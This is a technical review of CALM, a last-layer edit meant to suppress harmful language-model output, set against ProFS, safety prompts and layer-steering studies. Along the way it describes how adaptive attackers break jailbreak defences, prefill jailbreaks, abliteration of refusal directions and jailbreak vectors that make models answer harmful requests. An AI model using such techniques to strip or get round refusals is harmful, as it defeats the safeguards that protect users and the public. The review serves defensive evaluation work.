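*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied this standard to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and against hidden instructions in documents. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. When attackers could adapt to each defence, the rates exceeded 90% for most of the defences. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't just exploited flaws in the scoring. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who often found weaknesses that automatic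 methods had missed.

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) summarises earlier work in which informed attackers also systematically bypassed the leading defences that work on hidden states. It emphasises that these included monitors using thousands of dimensions, which one might have hoped would impose too many conditions for an attacker to satisfy at once.

None of this proves that a last-layer edit would fail, but CALM's directions are fixed, so an attacker who knows them can look for harmful answers that don't depend on them. Dang and colleagues leave testing against such attackers to future work. They test seven kinds of jailbreak, most of them several years old, so a high score is only early evidence that CALM resists jailbreaks.

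A fair test also requires stating what the attacker can access. An attacker who sees only the model's answers has a harder task than one who has its logits or weights. If the model is open, the test should give the attacker full access.

### A minimum set of tests

Perplexity and the Unsafe Win Rate are useful for choosing *K* quickly, but they can't support a claim that an edit removes harmful content and preserves performance. At a minimum, that claim needs the following tests, each on the same model with and without the edit:

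1. **Freshly written answers to harmful requests.** A few hundred varied requests that played no part in finding the directions, with several sampled answers to each and the same length limit. Both the rate per answer and the rate per request should appear in the results.
2. **Human labels.** People who don't know which version wrote an answer should label a random sample from both, including answers that the judge called safe. The researchers can then correct the measured rates.
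3. **A control for damage.** Random directions that disturb harmless text as much as the chosen ones, plus a separate score for how useful the remaining answers are.
4. **Harmless requests.** XSTest or a similar collection, scored for helpfulness as well as refusal, and long tasks in mathematics, programming and everyday writing.
5. **Informed attackers.** People and automatic methods that know the directions and can adapt to the edit, with a stated budget and enough attempts to detect rare failures.

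## Results of whitened projection on Llama 3, Phi-3 and Gemma 2

Belo and colleagues tested CALM by measuring the perplexity of answers from existing datasets and by having automatic raters judge new answers from the edited models. New answers improved most clearly in models with little or no working safety training. In the safety-trained versions of Phi-3 and Gemma 2, CALM mostly reduced the number of harmless answers.

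### Models, data and settings

The main tests cover eight models. Llama 3 (8 billion weights) and Gemma 2 (2 billion) each come in pretrained, instruct and abliterated versions, and Phi-3 Mini comes in instruct and abliterated versions. The pretrained versions have only learned to predict text. Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights was used only to read the concept axes.

The researchers measured perplexity on a validation split of LLM-LAT, the dataset that also supplied the harmful and harmless answers used to find the directions. All but one of the win rates in the main results are multiples of 1/990, so the split probably has 990 pairs. The researchers also used this split to choose *K*, so the results on it somewhat overstate how well the method works. Other tests used the longer conversations in HarmfulQA and 1,000 prompts from AdvBench, half of them harmful instructions and half provocations,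 such as threats and discriminatory statements.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) introduced LLM-LAT in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. They used Mistral 7B to generate harmful requests based on those in AdvBench. Zephyr 7B generated the compliant answers, and Llama 2 7B Chat, which was instructed to refuse, generated the harmless ones.

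The "safe" answers are therefore refusals. Their perplexity doesn't measure whether the edited model can still explain a recipe or fix a computer program, so an edit could ruin both abilities and still get a perfect score. Every harmful answer also has Zephyr's style and every refusal has Llama 2's, so the directions and the win rates may partly reflect the difference between the two models' styles. AdvBench isn't a fully independent test either, because the LLM-LAT requests derive from it, though its own prompts weren't used to find the directions.

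#### The ProFS baseline

Belo and colleagues tried CALM with *K* = 1, 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20, and ProFS with 5, 10, 15 and 20. In the ProFS paper, Uppaal and colleagues used 2 directions for GPT-2 and 10 for every other model. Belo and colleagues say their range goes beyond the 15 concepts that the ProFS paper recommends, but the 15 in that paper's settings is the first layer edited in models such as Mistral 7B.

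Belo and colleagues also don't specify which layers they edited with ProFS in the CALM experiments, or which pairs of answers they used to find the directions. They refer readers to a code repository for the parameters. The original ProFS method changes a feed-forward matrix in every layer from a middle one upwards.

The researchers credit whitening for CALM's better perplexities. But if they implemented ProFS as originally described, the two methods also differ in the layers involved and in whether they subtract one answer in a pair from the other, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of whitening. They don't report the obvious control, a projection at the last layer without whitening.

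### Perplexity on the validation pairs

Each cell below gives the average perplexity of the safe answers, then of the unsafe ones. A good edit raises the second number without changing the first.

| Model | Unedited | ProFS, *K* = 10 | ProFS, *K* = 20 | CALM, *K* = 2 | CALM, *K* = 10 | CALM, *K* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, pretrained | 5.25 / 3.92 | 8.38 / 7.54 | 10.41 / 9.88 | 5.42 / 4.13 | 7.64 / 7.87 | 10.55 / 12.87 |
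| Llama 3, instruct | 3.90 / 5.85 | 3.93 / 5.86 | 3.91 / 5.84 | 3.93 / 5.95 | 4.76 / 7.20 | 5.59 / 8.81 |
| Llama 3, abliterated | 5.47 / 6.03 | 6.05 / 8.68 | 7.92 / 12.27 | 5.45 / 6.77 | 9.32 / 10.64 | 13.19 / 18.80 |
| Phi-3, instruct | 2.27 / 5.16 | 5.00 / 32.02 | 12.99 / 123.09 | 2.42 / 6.17 | 2.61 / 9.72 | 3.82 / 18.77 |
| Phi-3, abliterated | 9.32 / 6.12 | 14.01 / 15.73 | 16.27 / 18.41 | 10.06 / 7.19 | 13.72 / 14.39 | 17.66 / 19.29 |
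| Gemma 2, pretrained | 4.35 / 3.94 | 9.54 / 13.27 | 9.86 / 16.09 | over 150 | over 150 | over 150 |
| Gemma 2, instruct | 3.66 / 6.36 | 4.35 / 11.81 | 4.78 / 13.30 | 7.11 / 79.05 | over 150 | over 150 |
| Gemma 2, abliterated | 6.67 / 6.62 | 7.54 / 11.51 | 7.56 / 12.98 | 13.43 / 36.04 | over 150 | over 150 |

The next table gives the Unsafe Win Rate, in percent, for the same settings. Lower is better.

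| Model | Unedited | ProFS, *K* = 10 | ProFS, *K* = 20 | CALM, *K* = 2 | CALM, *K* = 10 | CALM, *K* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, pretrained | 77.88 | 62.83 | 58.48 | 76.36 | 54.95 | 44.65 |
| Llama 3, instruct | 22.42 | 22.73 | 22.32 | 21.82 | 24.24 | 22.42 or 25.42 |
| Llama 3, abliterated | 46.16 | 28.08 | 29.39 | 36.77 | 45.56 | 38.79 |
| Phi-3, instruct | 4.85 | 2.42 | 12.63 | 2.83 | 2.32 | 4.34 |
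| Phi-3, abliterated | 74.75 | 50.61 | 50.40 | 69.90 | 50.61 | 49.09 |
| Gemma 2, pretrained | 62.22 | 33.64 | 25.96 | 48.28 | 39.90 | 34.95 |
| Gemma 2, instruct | 12.12 | 6.87 | 7.37 | 5.86 | 2.93 | 3.33 |
| Gemma 2, abliterated | 51.21 | 28.48 | 22.22 | 28.79 | 21.82 | 3.74 |

CALM looks best on Phi-3 Instruct with *K* = 10, where the perplexity of the unsafe answers rose by 88% and that of the refusals by only 15%. The win rate fell from 4.85% to 2.32%. This is a net change of just 25 pairs out of 990, because the model already preferred the refusal in almost every pair.

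On abliterated Llama 3 with *K* = 20, the edit tripled the perplexity of the unsafe answers but also more than doubled that of the refusals. The win rate fell less than with *K* = 2, which barely changed the perplexity of the refusals. With *K* = 5, the win rate rose to 54.55%. So removing more directions doesn't steadily increase this model's preference for refusals.

For Llama 3 Instruct, the win rate with *K* = 20 is 25.42% in the paper's main table and 22.42% in two appendix tables. The lower figure is probably right, since 22.42% is 222 pairs out of 990 and no whole number of pairs gives 25.42%. The unedited model's rate is also 22.42%, so if the lower figure is right, removing 20 directions made both kinds of answer less likely but didn't change how often the unsafe one wins.

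CALM badly degraded Gemma 2. Perplexity exceeded 150 once *K* reached 2 in the pretrained version and 5 in the other two, while with ProFS it never rose above 17. Low win rates, such as 3.74%, therefore mean very little for the Gemma models with such high perplexity.

Belo and colleagues present Llama 3 Instruct as a clear example of CALM's advantage. They write that ProFS raised the perplexity of the model's refusals by "+1 to +3" and that CALM lowered it by 2 points. In their tables, these changes are hundredths of a point. ProFS raised the perplexity from 3.90 to between 3.91 and 3.93, and CALM with *K* = 1 lowered it to 3.88. Differences this small have no practical importance. CALM had a larger effect on the unsafe answers, but only with higher values of *K*, which also made refusals less likely.

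ProFS had almost no effect on this instruct model, which is odd because it doubled the perplexity of refusals in the pretrained version. Perhaps ProFS found directions that the instruct model hardly uses. An error in the baseline could also explain the result, which is one reason the missing details matter.

### The point score

The researchers give a point to the method with the best value on each measure for each model, for a total of 24 points across eight models and three measures. CALM got 17 points: seven for the perplexity of safe answers, six for the perplexity of unsafe answers and four for the win rate. ProFS got the other seven, with one, two and four points on the same measures.

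A method can earn points with different settings, although an operator has to pick one. On abliterated Llama 3, for example, CALM won the point for safe answers with *K* = 2 and the point for unsafe answers with *K* = 20.

An edit can also score well by doing very little. All seven of CALM's points for safe answers came from *K* = 1 or 2, values that the researchers didn't try with ProFS. An edit that removed nothing would beat both methods on this measure for six of the eight models.

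Counting only the four values of *K* that both methods share, and still leaving out settings with a perplexity above 150, turns CALM's 17–7 lead into a 14–10 lead for ProFS. ProFS leads by five points to three on both safe answers and the win rate, and the methods tie at four points each on unsafe answers. This comparison isn't fair either, because removing 5 directions at one layer is not equivalent to removing 5 in each of many layers. But it shows how much the score depends on the choice of settings.

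When single settings are compared, neither CALM nor ProFS seems better in general. On pretrained Llama 3, CALM with *K* = 15 beats ProFS with *K* = 20 on all three measures (8.59 against 10.41 for safe answers, 10.11 against 9.88 for unsafe ones, and a win rate of 44.75% against 58.48%). On abliterated Llama 3, ProFS with *K* = 20 beats CALM with *K* = 10 on all three. On abliterated Phi-3, the two methods perform almost equally.

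### Multi-turn conversations

HarmfulQA has several safe and several unsafe conversations for each question. The researchers averaged the perplexity of each kind before comparing the two, and used only settings that had done well on the validation pairs. They left out the pretrained models, which aren't built for conversation. The table gives safe perplexity, unsafe perplexity and win rate for each method at the setting where its win rate was lowest.

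| Model | Unedited | ProFS | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, instruct | 3.51 / 4.39 / 3.42% | 3.51 / 4.41 / 3.36% | 3.66 / 4.72 / 2.00% |
| Llama 3, abliterated | 3.86 / 4.52 / 12.40% | 4.04 / 4.84 / 10.04% | 4.01 / 4.81 / 9.72% |
| Phi-3, instruct | 2.02 / 2.97 / 0.00% | 3.70 / 4.68 / 2.21% | 2.13 / 3.14 / 0.00% |
| Phi-3, abliterated | 2.44 / 3.13 / 5.78% | 2.90 / 4.04 / 5.47% | 3.26 / 4.97 / 2.52% |

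CALM got nine of the twelve points here. Its advantage is more convincing than on the validation pairs, because neither method's directions came from this dataset and CALM had the lowest win rate for every model. Most of the improvements over the unedited models are small, though. The unedited Phi-3 Instruct already had a rate of 0, so the "perfect" 0 that Belo and colleagues highlight for that model means only that CALM didn't raise the rate. ProFS raised it to as much as 82% with one of its other settings.

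The score leaves out Gemma because its perplexities were high even before any edit. Including it would have given CALM more points. On Gemma 2 Instruct, CALM lowered the win rate from 99.63% to 40.78%, while ProFS lowered it only to 97.79%. But CALM also raised perplexity from 28 to 38 on the safe conversations and from 14 to 40 on the unsafe ones, so it is hard to call the result a success.

### Comparison with a safety prompt

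Telling a model to give harmless answers is a much simpler way to make it safer. The researchers tested such a prompt with and without CALM on the six instruct and abliterated models. The table shows win rates on the validation pairs, in percent.

| Model | Unedited | Prompt | CALM | CALM and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, instruct (*K* = 5) | 22.42 | 17.98 | 20.10 | 16.16 |
| Llama 3, abliterated (*K* = 2) | 46.16 | 38.38 | 36.77 | 30.81 |
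| Phi-3, instruct (*K* = 2) | 4.85 | 4.24 | 2.83 | 2.12 |
| Phi-3, abliterated (*K* = 20) | 74.75 | 74.85 | 49.09 | 49.19 |
| Gemma 2, instruct (*K* = 2) | 12.12 | 9.80 | 5.86 | 5.35 |
| Gemma 2, abliterated (*K* = 2) | 51.21 | 49.70 | 28.79 | 24.55 |

For Llama 3 Instruct, the prompt alone beat CALM. For the abliterated version, the prompt did nearly as well as CALM and lowered the perplexity of the refusals from 5.47 to 5.06, whereas CALM left it about the same. On abliterated Phi-3, the prompt had no effect. Combining the prompt with CALM gave the lowest win rate for five of the six models, which suggests that they work in different ways.

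Belo and colleagues consider the comparison with a safety prompt not entirely fair, since developers train instruct models to follow instructions. That is a reasonable scientific point, but an operator who can get the same benefit from a one-sentence prompt has little reason to install CALM. The case for CALM would be stronger under a jailbreak, because an attacker who gets the model to ignore its safety prompt still can't make it skip a matrix multiplication. The researchers tested the prompt only with perplexity, so their results don't show how the two methods compare when a model writes its own answers to hostile prompts.

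### Newly written answers

For the generation tests, the models answered the LLM-LAT validation prompts and both halves of AdvBench. They answered the harmful instructions a second time with the opening of a harmful answer inserted, a common jailbreak that pushes the model to continue in the same way. Llama 3.3 70B judged whether each answer was harmless.

The table shows the number of harmless answers before and after the edit. Each AdvBench column has 500 prompts.

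| Model and *K* | Harmful instructions | With harmful opening | LLM-LAT prompts | Provocations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, pretrained (15) | 10 → 31 | 10 → 37 | 21 → 54 | 31 → 65 |
| Llama 3, instruct (5) | 4 → 4 | 2 → 5 | 60 → 68 | 72 → 79 |
| Llama 3, abliterated (2) | 26 → 28 | 8 → 11 | 27 → 24 | 109 → 94 |
| Llama 3, abliterated (20) | 26 → 103 | 8 → 87 | 27 → 169 | 109 → 149 |
| Phi-3, instruct (10) | 166 → 150 | 8 → 20 | 411 → 409 | 105 → 101 |
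| Phi-3, abliterated (20) | 28 → 39 | 12 → 21 | 43 → 77 | 100 → 103 |
| Gemma 2, pretrained (1) | 46 → 31 | 5 → 14 | 33 → 29 | 49 → 44 |
| Gemma 2, instruct (2) | 28 → 22 | 34 → 8 | 164 → 143 | 65 → 49 |
| Gemma 2, abliterated (2) | 4 → 5 | 5 → 4 | 9 → 20 | 80 → 95 |

Abliterated Llama 3 with *K* = 20 had by far the largest gains, which were too large to be due to chance. Even so, only 103 of its 500 answers to harmful instructions were harmless. With *K* = 2, the setting for which CALM got credit for leaving refusals intact, the edit barely changed what the model wrote.

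The setting that worked also more than doubled the perplexity of refusals. Some of the 103 answers may have been harmless because they were confused or useless, and the researchers didn't rate their quality separately.

Perplexity was a poor predictor of how safe the answers were. For abliterated Llama 3, the win rate was slightly better with *K* = 2 than with *K* = 20, but only *K* = 20 made the answers much safer. For Phi-3 Instruct, *K* = 10 improved the win rate and nearly doubled the perplexity of unsafe answers, yet the number of harmless answers to plain harmful instructions fell from 166 to 150. With *K* = 2 it fell to 139. The edit seems to have interfered slightly with the model's existing safety training, which was already producing harmless answers. The edit clearly helped only on prompts with a harmful opening, and only 20 of 500 answers to those were harmless.

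#### Counting wins

Testing eight models on four sets of prompts gives 32 comparisons. CALM produced more harmless answers than the unedited model in 23 of them, and more than ProFS in 17.

| Models | Wins over the unedited model | Wins over ProFS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (three versions) | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-3 (two versions) | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Gemma 2 (three versions) | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

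Belo and colleagues' claim that CALM reliably outperformed both baselines on Phi-3 in nearly all settings holds only for the abliterated version. On Phi-3 Instruct, CALM did worse than ProFS on three of the four sets of prompts.

For most models, the researchers ran CALM with two values of *K* and compared the better result on each set of prompts with the unedited model's single result. Using the better single value of *K* for each model still gives CALM 22 wins and a tie in the 32 comparisons. With the worse value, it wins only 14, so an operator would need a reliable way to choose *K*. Several wins are also tiny, such as 5 harmless answers against 2.

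Some of the zeros in the results look like missing data. ProFS barely changed the perplexities of Llama 3 Instruct, yet the model's harmless answers to LLM-LAT prompts dropped from 60 to 0 with both values of *K*. Gemma 2 Instruct with CALM at *K* = 1 gave 204 harmless answers to LLM-LAT prompts but none on the three AdvBench tests, although removing a second direction restored some. At least one of CALM's 17 wins over ProFS depends on such a zero.

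#### A puzzle about the judge

The counts for unedited Llama 3 Instruct are hard to believe. The judge found only 4 harmless answers to 500 harmful instructions, fewer than the 26 from the version with refusals largely disabled. Yet Sheshadri and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 8.6% for direct harmful requests to the same instruct model, and they suspect that even this was too high. With harmful openings, they measured 48.8%, so about half of the attacks failed, whereas the judge in the CALM tests found 2 harmless answers in 500.

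Different prompts could explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it. The judge may not have counted plain refusals as harmless, or the researchers may have sent the prompts without the formatting that a chat model expects. Their paper doesn't include the judge's instructions, so it is impossible to tell. If refusals didn't count, the fall from 166 to 150 for Phi-3 Instruct might not mean that the model became less safe, and the gains elsewhere might be partly due to models answering vaguely instead of refusing. Reading a few dozen of the answers would probably settle the question.

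#### Toxicity

The toxicity classifier provides little additional evidence. The researchers report 13 wins, 8 ties and 11 losses for CALM against the unedited models, and 16 wins, 8 ties and 8 losses against ProFS. Most models wrote fewer than 20 toxic answers per set of prompts with any method, except when pretrained models responded to provocations. CALM cut the toxic responses of pretrained Llama 3 from 218 to 120, slightly better than the 134 with ProFS. For pretrained Gemma 2, CALM cut them from 147 to 123, while ProFS cut them to 59.

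The totals aren't quite reliable either. For abliterated Llama 3, the summary lists two losses for CALM against the unedited model, but the detailed counts include only one set of prompts on which CALM did worse.

### A success and a failure

Belo and colleagues print six pairs of answers from abliterated Llama 3. The first prompt is a provocation about burning down a school or workplace. The unedited model lists pros and cons, and the pros include modern renovations and "community bonding". The edited model leaves out the supposed benefits. It discusses why someone might feel that way, lists the consequences, and suggests counselling and ways to resolve the conflict. This is close to CALM's aim, because the user gets a relevant answer rather than a refusal and nothing in it encourages arson.

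In the last pair, the edit makes the answer worse. Even after abliteration, the unedited model turns down a request about illegal ways of earning money and suggests legal ones. The edited model gives a warning and then describes illegal activities in detail, which the researchers call a serious safety risk.

They classify a third example, about harassment, as only a partial improvement, because the edited answer still accepts the premise and proposes to intimidate people respectfully. They deserve credit for printing these cases, but six chosen examples can't show how often each kind of outcome occurs.

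### Missing tests and stated limitations

The researchers tested only one jailbreak, the inserted opening. They didn't test optimised attacks, in which a program searches for a prompt that jailbreaks a particular model. They counted harmless answers instead of reporting a standard attack success rate, and didn't test the edited models' general ability or whether they refuse harmless requests.

Sheshadri and colleagues had already used six kinds of attack and several tests of ordinary performance in 2024, in the paper that introduced the dataset behind CALM's directions. Their own defence fine-tunes a model while an adversary disturbs its hidden states to provoke harmful answers. On Llama 3 Instruct, it lowered the success rate of attacks that insert the opening of the model's answer from 48.8% to 6.8%, and that of an optimised attack from 19.7% to 0.9%. The model's score on MMLU fell from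 63.8% to 61.3%. CALM takes far fewer resources to set up, but it has no comparable numbers to set against these results. Its evaluation is also narrower than that of its baseline, ProFS, which Uppaal and colleagues checked on seven tests of general ability.

Belo and colleagues acknowledge several of the weaknesses. They advise caution about both automatic raters, partly because the judge often found few harmless answers. They tested only English text and treated harm as one broad category. They leave concepts that overlap in the hidden states to future work. Because they saw unstable results on other models, they expect that some models will need their own tuning. They also warn that someone could use the technique to censor legitimate speech.

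No independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Replication should be fairly easy, since the repository is meant to contain the code, parameters and data splits, and the models are small enough to run on a single graphics card. The most useful additions would be the judge's instructions, a projection without whitening, and a perplexity test on ordinary answers.

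## Editing the last layer compared with editing earlier layers

Belo and colleagues tested CALM only at the last layer, so their results can't show whether that is the best place to remove harmful content. Other researchers have compared layers, and most of them got better results from editing the middle of the model. But most of their edits add something to the hidden state, whereas CALM removes something, and the two kinds of edit can fail in different ways.

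### Steering at different depths

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared edits at four depths in one model. For each kind of jailbreak, they ran harmful requests with and without it and averaged the difference between the hidden states at the end of the request to get a "jailbreak vector". Subtracting this vector at every token should undo the jailbreak's effect. They tested each vector on 20 successful examples of each of 12 kinds of jailbreak, so the attack success rate without steering is 100%.

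The table shows the rate after steering Qwen1.5 14B, which has 40 layers. The middle column is an average over the 12 vectors.

| Layer | Jailbreak vectors (%) | Random vector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69 | 77 |
| 15 | 8 | 79 |
| 25 | 10 | 77 |
| 40 | 38 | 77 |

At layer 4, the vectors did only slightly better than a random one. At layer 40 they reached 38%, but many of the answers were a single repeated token, so that figure overstates how useful the edit was. Layer 20, which the researchers used for their main tests, averaged only 0.1%.

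The repetition at layer 40 resembles what happens when a steering vector is too strong. As a vector added before the final normalisation grows, the next-token probabilities depend less and less on the text. In the tests of all four layers in the table, the model always chose the most likely token, so it would repeat one token forever once the text stopped affecting the probabilities. Hidden states and the differences between them usually get longer in later layers, so the same multiplier can have a much stronger effect at layer 40 than at layer 15. A weaker vector might have worked better at layer 40. Testing several strengths at each layer would show how much of the failure is due to depth.

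An older experiment shows more clearly why a fixed vector has little control so late in the model. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, looked for vectors that make the smallest GPT-2 write a chosen sentence. They started with a random vector, added it to the hidden states, and adjusted it to make the sentence as likely as possible. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures word overlap with the target on a scale from 0 to 100.

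| Where they added the vector at every step | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Embedding | 34.0 |
| Layer 6 of 12 | 100.0 |
| Layer 7 of 12 | 100.0 |
| Just before the output head | 6.7 |

In the middle layers, adding the vector at only the first step still gave scores above 99. Later tokens could attend to the edited state, so one change affected the whole sentence. Just before the output head, a single change could directly affect only the first token. Even when added at every step, a fixed vector there shifts a given token's logit by the same amount each time, which is a poor way to put words in a particular order.

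But suppression is easier than producing one exact sentence, because the model only has to avoid harmful ones, and a different word near the start may be enough for that. A projection also changes with the context, while the vectors in this experiment were fixed. The score of 6.7 therefore shows that a fixed vector has little control at the output head, but an edit there might still suppress harmful text.

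#### Value steering

In two later papers, edits in the final layers made text less fluent. The edits were meant to steer models towards one of the ten human values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security or achievement.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called ConVA in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*. They train a linear classifier in each layer to tell whether a text expresses a given value, and steer the layers where the classifier is more than 90% accurate. They leave out the last five layers because steering them tended to make the output less fluent. They guess that these layers no longer process the value and instead arrange words.

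Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the same observation in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*. Their method, NeVA, strengthens or weakens a small share of the neurons in each layer. In Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, their classifiers did poorly in the early layers and edits in the final layers often damaged the text, so they chose layers 11 to 26 of 32. They give no figures for the loss of fluency, so it's hard to say how serious it was.

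The guess about arranging words is consistent with the vectors near the output. Jin and colleagues multiplied their layer-31 vectors for Llama 3 by the output head to see which tokens each one promoted. The achievement vector promoted "perseverance" and "Congratulations", and the hedonism vector promoted "indulge", "treats" and "gourmet". Adding such a vector at the end of the model mostly makes those words more likely, whether or not they fit the sentence.

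Strong steering can also damage text when applied in the middle of a model, though late layers may be more sensitive. When Subramani and colleagues steered "the taste is excellent!" towards a negative review, one setting produced "bitter" four times in a single sentence. In an example from Ball and colleagues, Vicuna 13B, steered at its middle layer, kept repeating "It is illegal".

### Adding a vector and removing a direction

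None of this evidence against the final layers comes from removing a direction, which may have a different effect from adding a fixed vector. A fixed vector added just before the output head shifts a given token's logit by the same amount at every step, so it promotes some tokens and suppresses others throughout the answer. The shift from CALM's projection instead depends on the current state *x*, and if *x* averages to μ, the shift averages to zero for every token.

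Suppose a word has a 1% probability at each step of a 100-token answer, so it appears about once. Adding a fixed vector that raises its logit by 2 increases its probability to about 7%, so it appears about seven times. Removing directions instead makes the word more likely at some steps and less likely at others. The model loses whatever ability those directions gave it to tell these steps apart, which will probably lead to vague or badly chosen words rather than one word repeated.

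Removal avoids this problem but can still damage the model. CALM ruined Gemma 2 by deleting one or a few directions, and ProFS made a model produce repeated code fragments by deleting the direction for frequent words.

ConVA falls between the two operations. It measures how strongly a state expresses the value and adds just enough of the vector to reach a target score, leaving the state unchanged if its score is already high enough. Like a projection, this sets one component to a chosen number. A projection such as CALM's uses the average, whereas ConVA uses a number at which the classifier gives a very high probability that the value is present. Yang, Wang and colleagues set that probability to between 88% and 98% when they ran ConVA for comparison. The loss of fluency in the last layers could therefore come from pushing states to an extreme, which CALM's edit doesn't do.

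#### Removal at different depths

The best comparison for removal comes from the ProFS experiments. Uppaal and colleagues removed toxic directions from the weights of different groups of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers.

| Layers edited | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.00 | 29.70 |
| 1–24 | 49.80 | 46.25 |
| 1–10 | 74.63 | 38.41 |
| 5–15 | 44.81 | 30.06 |
| 10–20 | 32.04 | 30.37 |
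| 15–24 | 26.83 | 32.50 |

Editing the first ten layers made the model far more toxic than leaving it alone. From there, toxicity fell as the edit moved later. Perplexity was lowest for the groups in the middle, so the last ten layers gave the largest drop in toxicity at a small cost in fluency. (The paper is inconsistent about the usual setting for GPT-2. The main text starts the edit at layer 11 and the appendix at layer 15.)

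These results favour late edits more than the steering experiments do, but they don't show the effect of editing the last layer alone, because every group contains at least ten layers. The edit also changes only what each layer's feed-forward part can output.

A second ProFS result may be more relevant to CALM. Uppaal and colleagues edited layers one at a time and added up the changes in token probabilities. The sum nearly matched the change from editing the same layers together, and the later layers had stronger effects. If the edits worked mainly by altering what later layers compute, they would probably interfere with one another and the sum would not match so closely. So each layer seems to add its own share of toxic wording more or less directly to the output, and an edit after the last layer could remove all of those shares at once. This is a reasonable argument for last-layer editing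 to remove insults and swearing, but harmful instructions may depend much more on what the layers compute together.

#### Why the search for a refusal direction stopped early

Arditi and colleagues considered only candidates from the first 80% of each model's layers when they chose their refusal direction. They excluded later layers because a direction close to the output might stop refusals simply by blocking the tokens that refusals start with, such as "I", and they wanted a more general feature. The exclusion reflects what they were looking for, so it isn't evidence that late edits work badly.

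It is unclear whether CALM's directions represent harm or only the words that harmful answers tend to use. If they represent only the words, the edit can still be useful, but an attacker may get around it by asking for the same content in different words.

### Removing the harm signal before the model decides

Editing an early or middle layer affects more of the model's computation, including the part that determines whether it refuses a request. Such an edit can therefore interfere with refusals, a risk that a last-layer edit mostly avoids.

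Ball and colleagues measured a model's internal representation of how harmful a request is. They had ChatGPT rewrite harmful questions as harmless ones with similar wording, then took the average difference between the model's hidden states for the two versions as a harmfulness vector. Adding this vector to harmless questions made models refuse them. Vicuna 13B, for example, refused a question about where to find online gardening communities.

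In most of the models, effective jailbreaks made the hidden state at the end of the request align less with this vector. But the size of the drop didn't predict how well a jailbreak worked. Placing the harmful request among unrelated requests for poems caused one of the largest drops but succeeded on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B. A role-play prompt with an amoral chatbot caused a smaller drop and succeeded on 97%. Ball and colleagues suggest that a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply, for instance because its training to follow instructions has a stronger effect.

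To find out how much the signal matters, they removed the harmfulness component from each jailbreak vector and steered with what was left. The table shows average attack success rates, which again started at 100%.

| Model | Full jailbreak vector (%) | Without the harmfulness component (%) | Random vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
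| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 58.3 | 80.3 |

In four of these five models, much of the protection came from restoring the harmfulness signal. In MPT 7B, the signal hardly needed restoring, so jailbreaks must also work in some other way.

Suppose an operator removes harmful directions at layer 10 of a chat model, hoping to make it safer. When a user asks for a bomb recipe, the later layers then receive a representation of the request that is about as harmful as that of an average text. The model may no longer refuse, and its later layers may still have enough information about chemistry and explosives to write the answer. This is an inference from how the signal works, not a result that Ball and colleagues report.

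Abliteration comes close to testing whether removing a model's sense of harm also weakens its refusals. The refusal direction it removes also comes from comparing harmful and harmless instructions, so anyone who finds "harmful directions" this way and projects them out through the whole model may be jailbreaking it. But it is unclear whether the removed direction carried the sense of harm, the decision to refuse, or both. The harmfulness vector is ambiguous in the same way, because it is taken at the end of the request, where the decision to refuse also appears. When Ball and colleagues instead averaged over all the tokens of the request, they still found drops in harmfulness under jailbreaks, but the drops were smaller in most models.

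They also tested the opposite of their defence by adding jailbreak vectors to plain harmful requests. Qwen then answered 27–93% of the requests, depending on the vector, compared with none for a random vector. Vicuna 13B answered 34–83%, compared with 3% for a random vector. In most of the models, these vectors point partly away from harmfulness, so the result is consistent with the hazard. But the vectors also contain other components, and adding a vector isn't the same as removing a direction.

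GPT-2 has no refusal training, so lost refusals can't explain why its toxicity rose after ProFS edits to early layers. More likely, the edits gave later layers states unlike any they received in training. Uppaal and colleagues also print answers in which an edited Mistral 7B turns down requests to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi and to build a phishing site. These answers are weak evidence that edits from the middle layers upwards leave refusals intact, because the unedited model also began its phishing answer by saying that it couldn't be done, and the edited model went on to say that the user would probably succeed and then get caught.

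A direct test would remove the same directions from one chat model at several depths and count how many plain harmful requests the model then answers. It should use both CALM's directions and directions computed from requests, because CALM's come from finished answers and might overlap less with the signal that triggers a refusal.

An edit after the last layer doesn't change the model's decision to refuse, but it can interfere with generating the text of the refusal. CALM slightly reduced the number of harmless answers from Phi-3 Instruct, perhaps because it moves states that lead to a refusal towards the average.

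### What stays in the earlier layers

Editing only the last layer leaves the earlier computation unchanged, so the edit has to stop a harmful answer again at every token. An early edit that works could prevent the model from preparing the answer at all. But the layers after an early edit may rebuild what it removed, using related information still in the hidden state. This can't happen after a last-layer edit because no layers follow it.

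Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, studied a similar gap between what a model represents and what it writes. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people told not to think of a white bear found it hard not to. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights to describe scenes, with instructions to include a concept, instructions not to mention it, or no instructions about it. The 17 kinds of concept ranged from white bears to weapons and fraud. They then used linear classifiers to estimate from the model's hidden states whether the concept was present.

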